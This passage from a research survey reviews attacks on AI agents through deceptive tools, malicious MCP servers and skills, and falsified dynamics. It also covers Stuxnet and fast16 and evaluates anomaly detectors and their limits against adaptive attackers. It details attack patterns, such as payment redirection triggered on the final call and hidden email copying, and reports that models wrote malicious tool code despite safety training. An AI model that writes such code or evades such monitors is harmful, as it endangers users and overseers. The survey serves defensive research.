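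Changing the models themselves wasn't much more effective. The best retraining method reduced the adoption of false search results by at most 4.7 percentage points. In three models, a simple classifier distinguished honest from corrupted executor returns using the model's internal activity, with an AUC of at least 0.993. The models therefore contained information about the corruption that they often did not use. Adjusting this activity directly made them adopt fewer false results, but strong adjustments also lowered accuracy when the executor was honest.

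### Tools that work normally until the final call

An agent might test an unfamiliar tool before relying on it. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools designed to pass such tests. For instance, a payment tool might handle several small payments correctly, then redirect a payment only when it is large and the agent has turned off confirmation. The harm depends on the combination of settings in the final call, so no single message has to look suspicious.

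The benchmark contains 1,970 episodes, built from tasks in five existing test suites. In each episode, the agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final call. Each malicious tool has a matched harmless version with the same interface. The defence must either execute or reject the final call.

The researchers' own defence, VISTA-Guard, counts irregularities in the trial calls, such as warnings or a returned object whose identifier doesn't match the requested one. It also lists the settings of the final call. A small language model, trained on other episodes from the benchmark, turns this evidence into a risk score, and the defence rejects the final call if the score exceeds a threshold.

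Yan and colleagues combine the two possible errors into one score:

$$G=\max(0,\ 100-2A-1.5R)$$

Here $A$ is the percentage of harmful calls that the defence accepts and $R$ is the percentage of harmless calls that it rejects. A defence that accepts every call or rejects every call scores zero.

| Defence | Harmful calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
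| VISTA-Guard with Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| Same model, trial calls only | 12.8% | 41.1% |
| Same model, final call only | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Simple text classifier, same evidence | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4, without training on the benchmark | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing defences | 100% | 0% |

The best version scored 84. VISTA-Guard scored 57 on unfamiliar kinds of tools from two other benchmarks. It accepted only 2.4% of harmful calls there but rejected 25.5% of harmless ones, which would be a serious nuisance in daily use.

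The comparison with GPT-5.4 and the existing defences is uneven, because only VISTA-Guard and the text classifier were trained on examples of this attack. The Llama 3.1 results are more informative. When the defence saw only the final call, it rejected nearly every harmless call, which shows that it normally relies heavily on irregularities in the trial calls.

That reliance is also its main weakness. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three trial calls reported a mismatch before the tool did any harm. A more careful attacker could make the malicious tool behave exactly like the honest one until the final call. The trial calls would then provide no evidence, and the defence would have only the information that led it to reject 89% of harmless calls. Yan and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence to future work. They also don't measure how often an agent would propose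 the harmful call, since the benchmark supplies it.

### Malicious code in tools that work

The agents in these experiments could have noticed a wrong answer or an irregular response, but Hu and colleagues examined harmful tools whose output can be entirely correct. They used language models to write code for 13 kinds of harm, including stealing passwords, deleting files and slowing the computer down. They then inserted this code into 5,727 real tools from public platforms, so that it would run whenever an agent called the tool. In a sample of 130, every tool still worked as advertised while also doing the harm.

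Writing the malicious code cost between one and four US cents per tool with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro, and the models' safety training didn't stop them from writing it.

Hu and colleagues tested six scanners on the altered tools and on 1,147 software projects they presumed harmless. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, while Bandit and Semgrep search code for suspicious patterns. The other three use language models and are meant for agent tools. The ranges below show how results varied by kind of harm, from the easiest to detect to the hardest, and by category of harmless software.

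| Scanner | Altered tools missed | Harmless projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 98–100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 3–31% | 51–82% |
| Semgrep | 0.5–65% | 8–27% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 45–82% | 22–47% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 10–100% | 0–2% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 36–73% | 26–59% |
| All six combined | 0.5–22% | 51–82% |

The combined scanner classified 81% of the 8,174 samples correctly. This is worse than flagging every sample as malicious, which would have been right 86% of the time because 7,027 of the samples were malicious.

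The false alarms would matter much more on a real platform, where most tools are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects are malicious. At the study's average rates, the combined scanner would catch about 9 of them and flag about 650 harmless projects. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools from the harmless set and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

The study tests the tools and the scanners but assumes that a user has already installed the tool and an agent has chosen it. It doesn't show how often that happens, though attackers have published malicious packages in real registries.

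### What could protect an agent

Filters that make agents more suspicious can also make them worse at ordinary tasks. Zhan and colleagues tested one that screens out statistically unusual text and another that tells the agent to scrutinise tool returns. Both stopped the fake-paper attack completely. The first reduced the success rate of false evidence from 41% to 22%, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 83% to 48%. With the second, the two rates fell to 14% and 54%.

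The most direct defense against a tool that behaves differently from its description is to confirm its results independently. After a payment, for example, the agent can read the bank's record through a connection that the payment tool doesn't control. None of the four studies tested this defense. Zhan and colleagues propose cross-checking sources and tracking where information came from, but leave both for later work.

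A bank record would show a redirected payment, but not that the tool had also copied a password file. To detect the copying, someone has to monitor the files and network connections that the tool uses. To make sure their malicious code worked, Hu and colleagues ran it in an isolated environment and recorded changes to files, databases and network traffic. A platform could test new tools this way before publishing them. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and their code caused harm on every run. A tool with a hidden trigger, like those in *Trust No Tool*, could pass the test and cause harm later.

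A second tool is a useful check if the attacker doesn't control it too. Two code executors from unrelated suppliers are unlikely to give the same false result, but two search engines may find the same false web page. If two tools disagree, the agent learns that something is wrong but not which tool to believe. It must also handle the disagreement well, and the agents tested by Zhan and colleagues often didn't. Even when half of their search results were unpoisoned, they gave the wrong verdict more than half the time.

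Adding a tool for a different step of the task provides no such check. When Yang and colleagues gave agents one tool to find a fact and another to calculate with it, accuracy was above 98%, but it fell to between 20% and 26% when both tools were corrupted.

A digital signature can show who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since. This would stop an intruder from replacing a trusted tool with a malicious copy, but it doesn't protect against a developer who signs malicious code. With a reproducible build, anyone can also compile the published source code and confirm that it produces the program users receive. Someone still has to find the harmful part of that source code, and the scanners in *MalTool* were bad at this. If the tool runs on the developer's own computers, the user can't inspect the running program. None of the four studies tested signed or reproducible tools.

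Limiting a tool's permissions can stop an attack that nobody has recognised. A currency converter that can't read files or open network connections can't steal passwords, whatever its code contains. Hu and colleagues warn that such rules are hard to write, since loose ones leave gaps and strict ones stop legitimate tools from working. Some harmful actions also fall within the permissions a tool needs. A payment tool, for example, must be able to send money. The user can cap the amount or restrict payments to approved accounts, but the account restriction works only if the bank or another program outside the tool enforces it. Permissions also don't prevent false answers, because a search tool needs no special access to return the wrong account number.

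## Documented incidents and field measurements

In the laboratory studies of deceptive tools, the user had already installed one when the experiment began. Records from outside the laboratory show what real attackers have done, though not how often. The best-documented attack on the behaviour of machinery is Stuxnet, malicious software built to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It attacked industrial controllers, which run fixed programs and don't learn.

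### Stuxnet

The plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, whose rotors spin gas at very high speed. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed Stuxnet's code alongside the plant's design and described two separate attacks on the rotors.

Stuxnet's older attack, in a sample that someone submitted to a virus-checking service in 2007, combined a dynamics attack through the action channel with an observation attack. It took over the controllers that protect the centrifuges and recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then raised the gas pressure by closing valves so that gas kept flowing in but couldn't escape, and replayed the recording in a loop to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the false readings, and its commands no longer had any effect.

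The newer attack, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. Stuxnet raised it from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought them back up. During the attack, it suspended the normal control program, which would have updated the speed stored in the controller's memory. Any monitoring software would have kept reading the last normal value, which looked right because rotor speed is normally constant. Many accounts claim that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings here too, but Langner found that it didn't.

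A monitor comparing the expected and reported speeds would have found no difference while the rotors turned a third too fast. The attackers hadn't falsified the noise of the rotors, though, and Langner notes that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

Both attacks altered machinery and falsified readings. With true pressure readings, the protection system would have released the gas. An attacker who wants to do damage for months in a monitored plant has good reason to combine the two in the same way. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) has the same combination in its threat model, in which the attacker sends the agent false feedback while steering the real system towards failure. An attacker who needs only a few seconds, such as someone oiling a floor, may not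 bother to falsify readings.

Nobody has established how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner points out that the number of infected controllers is unknown and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had other causes. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, up to ten percent of the plant's centrifuges could fail in a normal year, and its output rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010. A single controller in the protection system handled up to 984 centrifuges. At that failure rate, operators would have expected up to about eight of them to fail each month without any attack, so a few more failures would have been hard to notice. Langner infers that the attackers wanted the damage to go unnoticed, because the older attack monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before it caused a catastrophe.

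### A sabotaged simulator

An even older piece of malware, fast16, tampered with simulations by altering the results of high-precision calculation software. It dates from about 2005, but the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis only in April 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), SentinelOne concluded that fast16 spread across a facility's network so that every computer there would produce equivalent errors.

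Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the targeted programs, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware began tampering only when a simulated explosion compressed a material to a density that uranium reaches only in an imploding weapon. It then reduced output values such as pressure, in one version to as little as 1% of the correct figure. Symantec concludes that the target was nuclear weapons research.

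This is the closest real counterpart to the poisoned training simulators described earlier, although the users here were engineers rather than learning agents. The simulated physics was wrong only under the conditions that mattered to the attacker, so ordinary test runs would have looked normal. Repeating a calculation on another computer wouldn't have revealed the error if that computer was also infected.

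A different version of the program might have given a different answer. Symantec found that the attackers added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because users had noticed odd results and gone back to it. This explanation is a guess based on the order of the code, and how the users reacted is unknown.

### Tools that did more than they promised

The first widely reported malicious MCP server was a copy of the official server from Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses. Someone published the copy on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, under the name postmark-mcp. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. That version added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the developer.

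The security company Koi discovered the change. Postmark confirmed that the package was fake and secretly copied emails. Google's open-source security team recorded the same behaviour in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities.

The tool sent each email to the right person, so it could truthfully report success, but it changed the effect of the agent's action by adding a second recipient. Asking the first recipient for confirmation would not have revealed the extra recipient to the agent. The email logs would have shown the added address, and Postmark advised users to check them.

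The scale of the theft is much less certain than how it worked. The package had 1,643 downloads, which doesn't show how many people used it. Koi estimated that the package stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but calls this a guess. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails daily. Koi also says the tool had earned developers' trust over 15 harmless versions, but on the dates above those versions spanned two days.

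Similar cases followed in 2026 among agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a new task. The scripts run with the user's privileges. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues found an email skill that also blind-copied all messages to an attacker, and a calculator skill that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that sent the agent's queries through an attacker's server. The attacker could read the queries and would have been well placed to falsify the answers.

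The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported in December that servers posing as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges launched password-stealing software before the agent's first call. This single news report is weaker evidence than there is for the postmark-mcp case. If the report is accurate, trial calls like those in *Trust No Tool* would come too late to stop the software from launching.

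### Scans of public tools and skills

Liu and colleagues found their examples by searching two public registries. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined skills from two marketplaces. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of servers in the public MCP registry. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers running on the internet.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
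|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | Pattern search, then test runs and human review | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills, July–August 2026 | Review by a language model, plus test runs | About 5% flagged as malicious or suspicious |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers, August 2026 | Pattern search of source code | No hidden instructions found in tool descriptions; about 7.6% with a serious weakness |
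| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live MCP servers, July 2026 | Tests of the running servers | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |

The two figures for malicious skills differ by a factor of about thirty, largely because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues narrowed the skills to 4,287 suspicious ones, ran these in isolated environments containing fake passwords, and watched, for example, whether a skill sent the passwords away. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that had done something suspicious, and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. The registries later removed all 157 skills counted as malicious.

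The 5% found by Pandey and colleagues is the share of skills whose threat score passed a threshold. Human review of the flagged skills was unfinished, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The researchers read 140 unflagged skills in full and found no missed threats, which puts the miss rate at no more than about 2.1%. They left out the most and least popular skills and warn against treating their figures as rates for the whole marketplace.

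The 0.16% is a minimum. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious. About 2% were attacks that the test runs had missed, and 93% contained triggers that never fired during the 60-second test. The true share is about 0.2% if none of those triggers was malicious, and about 4% if all of them were. Neither estimate includes attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, which the researchers never ran.

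Counts of malicious skills are also a poor guide to the number of attackers. One attacker produced 54% of the malicious skills confirmed by Liu and colleagues. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and traced 81% to two accounts. Testing a detector on such a narrow sample can make it look far better than it is. VirusTotal ranked at the top on the skills found in public but near the bottom on the full range of attacks that Guo and colleagues assembled, and it missed nearly all the altered tools in *MalTool*.

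Liu and colleagues found 84% of the harmful elements in the malicious skills' written instructions and 8.5% in executable code. Harmful instructions are input attacks, like those hidden in tool descriptions, so many of the skills didn't attack dynamics.

#### Telling malice from carelessness

Half of the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined showed signs that they could run system commands, and 13% showed signs of access to passwords or keys. Because a skill can be dangerous without being malicious, the researchers scored intent separately from what a skill could access.

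The two studies of MCP servers mostly found carelessness. In *Exposed by Design*, 92% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of controlling access. Most of the serious weaknesses in Kraishan's scan were also settings that left a server open to strangers. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real. For one type of flaw, which lets outsiders run their own commands, only 7 of 42 were. The 7.6% in the table is corrected for these errors, down from 11.1%.

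That scan found no server with instructions hidden in its tool descriptions, but Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. The samples and scanners were different, and Kraishan's scanner could have missed disguised instructions, so the difference in results reflects the methods as much as the servers. None of the eight kinds of problem in Kraishan's scan was a tool with undisclosed behavior, so the scan could have missed a line like the one in postmark-mcp.

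Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. About 41% had changed while keeping the same identifiers, most often in their description. More worryingly, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most moves were probably routine, but users who had already installed these servers would have received no warning, and the registry can't distinguish a move from a takeover. It also doesn't record what a server's tools are supposed to do, so it can't show when that changes.

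### What the public record leaves out

No public report appears to confirm that an attacker has poisoned the environment dynamics of a reinforcement learner in use. Rani and Franceschetti study attacks on such learners, but the five real incidents they cite, including Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, all involved conventional control systems. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a learner trained on false dynamics may look like one that learned badly, and a company that discovered the cause would have little reason to publish it.

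The public record overrepresents attackers who were careless or unlucky. Nobody published an analysis of Fast16 for about two decades. The 2007 sample of Stuxnet attracted no attention until a much less discreet version was discovered in 2010, and Langner thinks the older attack might otherwise never have been found. Evidence can also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* reports that 42% of its confirmed servers were gone at a second check within three days.

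Few reports can also mean that few people are checking. In *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers uploaded a malicious server to public MCP marketplaces, and one marketplace labelled it safe.

Incident reports also can't establish a base rate, the share of all agents or tool calls that come under attack. Suppose investigators confirm ten malicious tools. If they catch half of all such tools, there are about twenty, but if they catch one in a hundred, there are about a thousand, and the ten cases aren't enough to tell which. Even a complete count of malicious listings wouldn't give the risk to users, because that also depends on how many people install each tool.

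## How dynamics-based detectors work and how they score in benchmarks

Dynamics-based detectors predict the results of an agent's actions and raise an alarm when the actual results differ. Researchers developed most of them to catch faults, such as a failing motor, but oil on the floor would also cause a mismatch.

### From a prediction to an alarm

A typical detector works in five steps:

1. It learns the normal dynamics. The developer records runs in an environment that seems clean and trains a model to predict each next state from the current state and the action.
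2. After every action, it computes the residual.
3. It scales the residual by the model's uncertainty. If the hospital robot ends up 4 cm from its predicted position, that means little on a carpet where the model is usually off by 4 cm, but a lot on a smooth floor where it is usually off by 1 cm.
4. It adds up the evidence over several actions, because a single large residual may be chance.
5. It compares the total with a threshold and raises an alarm if the total reaches it.

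Scaling prevents many false alarms, but it also lets an attacker make larger changes undetected wherever the model is uncertain. An extra slip of 4 cm would stand out on the smooth floor but could easily pass as normal on the carpet.

### A CUSUM calculation

The usual method for the fourth step is CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total $g_t$, which starts at zero:

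$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the residual at step $t$, $\nu$ is its normal average, and $k$ is a slack that absorbs small deviations. Suppose the robot's residual averages 2 cm on a dry floor and the slack is 1 cm. Each step adds the residual minus 3 cm to a running total, which can't fall below zero. The robot reaches an oily patch at step 4.

| Step | Floor | Residual (cm) | Residual minus 3 | Total |
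|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | Dry | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | Dry | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | Oily | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | Oily | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | Oily | 6 | +3 | 6 |

With a threshold of 2, the detector raises a false alarm at step 2. A threshold of 3 avoids this and detects the oil at step 5. A threshold of 6 makes false alarms on the dry floor less likely, but detects the oil one step later. A rule applied to each residual separately couldn't distinguish step 2 from step 4, since both residuals are 5 cm.

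The delay is also longer for smaller changes. If the oil raises the average residual to 5 cm, the total grows by about 2 per step and reaches a threshold of 20 in about ten steps. With an average of 3.5 cm, it takes about forty steps. If the average stays below 3 cm, the total keeps falling back to zero and the detector may never raise an alarm.

Developers can set the threshold without any examples of attacks. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues run the detector on clean episodes, record the highest total in each, and choose a threshold that only 1% of those totals exceed. "Out-of-distribution" in the title means unlike the conditions in which the agent trained.

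### Detectors that predict the next state

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early detector from five recurrent neural networks, which retain information about earlier observations. Each network predicted eight possible next observations, and the residual was the average distance from these predictions to the actual observation. Danesh and Fern compared this predictor with three others on seven simulated control tasks, using four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the dynamics, such as wind and altered gravity.

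Averaged over all predictors and tasks, the AUC was 0.94 for sensor faults but only 0.80 for changed dynamics. Removing memory lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.78 on a task where the agent swings up a jointed arm. With CUSUM, the detectors raised alarms about six steps after a change, but they also raised alarms on roughly one normal step in ten, a rate Danesh and Fern consider far too high for practical use.

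In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model that has since become a standard comparison. It trains several networks to predict a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and action. Each network then samples possible next states from its distribution. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes a version in which the score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest of these samples. When the networks are uncertain, their samples spread out and one is likely to land near the observed state, so the score already allows for uncertainty.

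PEDM is good at detecting large, sudden changes. Nasvytis and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with an arm. Its AUC was at least 0.90 for nine of ten severe disturbances, but between 0.59 and 0.82 for the minor ones. When random disturbances to the state became correlated over time without becoming larger, its AUC averaged 0.57, little better than chance, because each residual looked normal and only the sequence was unusual.

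A high AUC didn't guarantee an alarm, either. PEDM's AUC was 0.98 when a severe extra force acted on the arm, but with CUSUM and a threshold set from clean episodes, it almost never raised an alarm before the episode ended.

### Detectors that skip the prediction

Other detectors look for unusual patterns without predicting the next state. Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, which calculates hundreds of statistics for each state variable from the last ten observations. It then uses isolation forests, which measure how easily random cuts separate a data point from normal ones. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduces these statistics to two: the average over the last ten observations and a measure of how close the latest value is to the others.

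On the disturbances that changed the state and became correlated over time, DEEDEE's average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for DEXTER and 0.57 for PEDM. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, while PEDM took 4 minutes and DEXTER took 20 minutes. The roughly 600-fold saving in computation that Aljaafari and colleagues report is therefore relative to DEXTER, and DEEDEE trained about 110 times faster than PEDM.

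DEEDEE's two statistics aren't enough for every task. On four of the five severe disturbances to the reaching arm, DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99. DEEDEE's scores on that task were also mostly the same for minor and severe disturbances, which is odd, since larger changes should be easier to detect.

*Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) presents a detector that groups normal transitions into up to 1,024 clusters. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The detector raises an alarm when a new transition is too far from the nearest cluster centre.

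A small maze example shows why a detector should examine whole transitions. An agent moves up one square, but an attacker makes it perceive that it has moved up two. The agent often visits both squares, so a detector that checks only the current state finds nothing wrong, while one that checks the transition finds a two-square jump that never occurs in normal runs.

Majadas and colleagues tested their detector only on attacks that falsified observations, so the results are indirect evidence about dynamics attacks. With the default threshold, the detector caught between 61% and 100% of the altered transitions, depending on the task and the attack. But that threshold is the average distance of a cluster's clean transitions from its centre, so in most tasks many clean transitions would exceed it too. They don't give a false-alarm rate for this setting.

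### OOD-RL-Bench

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers used different disturbances and thresholds. OOD-RL-Bench tests eight detectors on the same nine disturbances in LunarLander, the simulated spacecraft task. Each detector learned from 30 clean runs and was then tested on 20 runs per disturbance. Each test run lasted up to 500 steps, and the disturbance began a third of the way through.

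Mittag and colleagues compared every disturbed step with the same step of a clean run that had the same random seed. This matters because some scores rise towards the end of a run even when nothing is wrong. One detector, which measures how quickly similar runs drift apart, had an AUC of 0.90 when they compared late steps with early ones, but 0.54 when they compared disturbed steps with the same steps of clean runs.

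PEDM had the highest average AUC, 0.874, followed by a detector based on statistics over a short window, at 0.839. The others scored between 0.50 and 0.73. The table gives the best detector for each disturbance and how long it took to raise an alarm. A delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised one.

| Disturbance | Best detector | AUC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
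| Missing readings | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | Density of normal states | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine command stuck | Density of normal states | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements enlarged gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
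| Movements enlarged after one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The first five disturbances changed only the recorded observations, and four of them were easy to detect. The last four changed the effects of the agent's actions and were harder to detect, as Danesh and Fern had also found.

Smaller changes were even harder to detect. The table's result for enlarged movements comes from a test in which the spacecraft moved 2.2 times as far as normal on each step. When it moved only 15% farther, PEDM's AUC fell to 0.61.

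PEDM was slow to raise alarms because its threshold was the highest score it gave any held-out clean transition. This rule avoids false alarms, but most disturbed steps also scored below the threshold. The detector based on window statistics had a slightly lower AUC of 0.899 for enlarged movements and raised an alarm after 27 steps on average. It would have been the better choice at these settings for an operator who needs a prompt warning.

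### When only one action changes

In the hardest test, movements changed only when the agent fired its main engine. After any other action, the spacecraft moved normally.

Suppose the hospital robot sometimes brakes before a junction and sometimes keeps going. It covers one metre when it brakes and two when it doesn't. If an attacker disables the brakes, the robot covers two metres even when it is commanded to brake. A detector that records only positions finds nothing unusual, because the robot has often covered two metres there. A detector that also records the brake command predicts one metre, so the residual is one metre.

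PEDM takes the action into account, but its AUC was only 0.636. The window statistics, which did well on most other disturbances, scored 0.489, about the same as chance.

The benchmark's scoring explains part of this difficulty, because it counts every step after the onset as disturbed, including steps when the main engine is off. If the agent fires the engine on 30% of steps, a detector that recognised all of those steps and gave the others normal scores would have an AUC of only $0.3+0.7\times0.5=0.65$. PEDM may therefore have been better at recognising the altered steps than its AUC indicates. Its failure to raise any alarm is a clearer weakness, since an alarm on any one of those steps would have been enough.

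### Comparing forward and backward predictions

A newer detector, ACTI, tries to separate surprising transitions from ones that are simply hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, train one model to predict the next state from the current one, and another to work backwards from the next state to the current one. Both models receive the action. The detector compares how likely each model finds the transition:

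$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

It then measures how far $i_t$ is from its normal value at that point in a clean run, divides that distance by the normal variation, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the two terms should partly cancel.

Mittag and colleagues compared ACTI with 14 other detectors on six simulated tasks, training ten policies for each. ACTI had the highest average AUC (0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM) and took 1.7 microseconds per transition, while PEDM took 222. ACTI without its backward model had about the same AUC and raised alarms slightly sooner, and they recommend using that version instead. Averaging over 20 steps helped much more than the backward model did, raising the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 in tests at a middle severity.

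The headline score is weak evidence of how well detectors catch altered dynamics, because it comes from three kinds of observation fault and a stuck actuator. For that score, the researchers used only disturbances whose severity they could control reliably in all six tasks. They tested other changes to the dynamics in three of the tasks, and the next table gives six of the eight results. Acrobot is the jointed arm, and Breakout is a simple version of the video game.

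| Task and disturbance | ACTI | ACTI without actions | PEDM | Window statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, all movements enlarged | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LunarLander, enlarged gradually | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Acrobot, all movements enlarged | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Acrobot, changed after one action | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Breakout, enlarged gradually | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
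| Breakout, changed after one action | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

ACTI's advantage over PEDM was small except in Breakout. More surprisingly, the version that ignored actions did about as well as the full one, even when only one action's effect had changed. This is probably because the policies were predictable. If the robot nearly always brakes at a certain spot, the detector can infer the action from the robot's position. Knowing the action should help more when an agent behaves differently in similar situations, but Mittag and colleagues didn't test that.

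The other three tasks used simulated bodies that run or walk. None of these changes to movement met the researchers' conditions in those tasks, mostly because the simulation became unstable or the effect was hard to grade. The study therefore gives no scores for altered friction or load on running or walking bodies.

### What the scores mean

An AUC of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen disturbed step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 87% of the time. It doesn't measure the number of false alarms, which depends on the threshold. In the ACTI study, most thresholds allowed alarms on about 5% of clean steps. At that rate, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would average one false alarm every two seconds.

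Such a threshold also makes detection look fast. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps on average to raise its first alarm after a change. ACTI's average delay was 11 steps. The comparison is rough, because ACTI averages its scores, so its false alarms tend to come in clusters. PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps in this study but 272 in OOD-RL-Bench. The two evaluations used different disturbances, but they also used different rules to set the threshold.

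The scores also come from faults whose onset and severity researchers set before the run, and the disturbance didn't respond to the detector. In the ACTI study, the researchers deliberately chose the severities without looking at any detector's results. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but an attacker would look for changes that the detector misses. The benchmarks already contain candidates, such as a 15% change in movement or a change that follows only one action. Even without an adaptive attacker, average scores over a list of faults can't show how a detector would do against the worst one.

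### Harmless change

The dynamics of a real environment also change for ordinary reasons. Danesh and Fern mention mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of others. A hospital robot may get new tyres, carry a heavier load or drive on a freshly polished floor. A software update may make its motors respond more sharply. For an agent that uses tools, an API update may change what a request does. Any of these changes can produce the same residuals as an attack.

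The benchmarks don't test whether a detector can ignore such changes. In OOD-RL-Bench, enlarged movements represent a new load or a different surface, and gradual enlargement represents stiffening joints or a loss of lubricant. Detectors score higher if they react to these changes. That is reasonable for finding faults, since a worn joint may need repair, but a high score isn't evidence that a detector can recognise an attack.

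Suppose a hospital's robots encounter 50 harmless changes in dynamics a year and one attack every ten years. A detector that notices every change will raise 500 alarms about harmless changes for each alarm about an attack. Better predictions won't improve this ratio, because the dynamics did change each time. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns and teach operators to ignore the detector.

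Information from outside the detector can help an operator find the cause of an alarm. If the cleaning staff record when they polish a floor, the operator can check whether the alarm has an innocent explanation. If only one robot slips in a corridor that ten robots use, the cause is more likely to be in that robot than in the floor. The operator can then retrain the model on the new conditions to stop the alarms. But if the change was an attack, the retrained detector will treat it as normal. SWAAP exploited this kind of update, and its false records passed a residual test.

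The robot doesn't always need to know the cause before it responds. It should slow down on a slippery floor whether someone polished it or poured oil on it. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next, such as whether to keep using the corridor, retrain the model or call security.

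## Detection against an attacker who knows the detector

Unlike the faults in the benchmarks, an adaptive attacker can choose harmful changes that keep the detector's score below its threshold. The harm it can do undetected depends on how different the agent's history looks with and without the attack. Information theory can measure that difference, which limits how well any detector can perform using the history alone.

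### A limit on every detector

Let $\rho(h)$ be the probability of a history $h$ without an attack, and $\rho'(h)$ its probability under attack. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D=\sum_h \rho'(h)\,\ln\frac{\rho'(h)}{\rho(h)}$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, use two standard inequalities to connect it to a detector's errors:

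$$\text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{D/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}\ \ge\ \tfrac12 e^{-D}$$

A detector that ignores the data and raises alarms at random has a total of 1. If $D$ is 0.02, no detector can get the total below 0.9.

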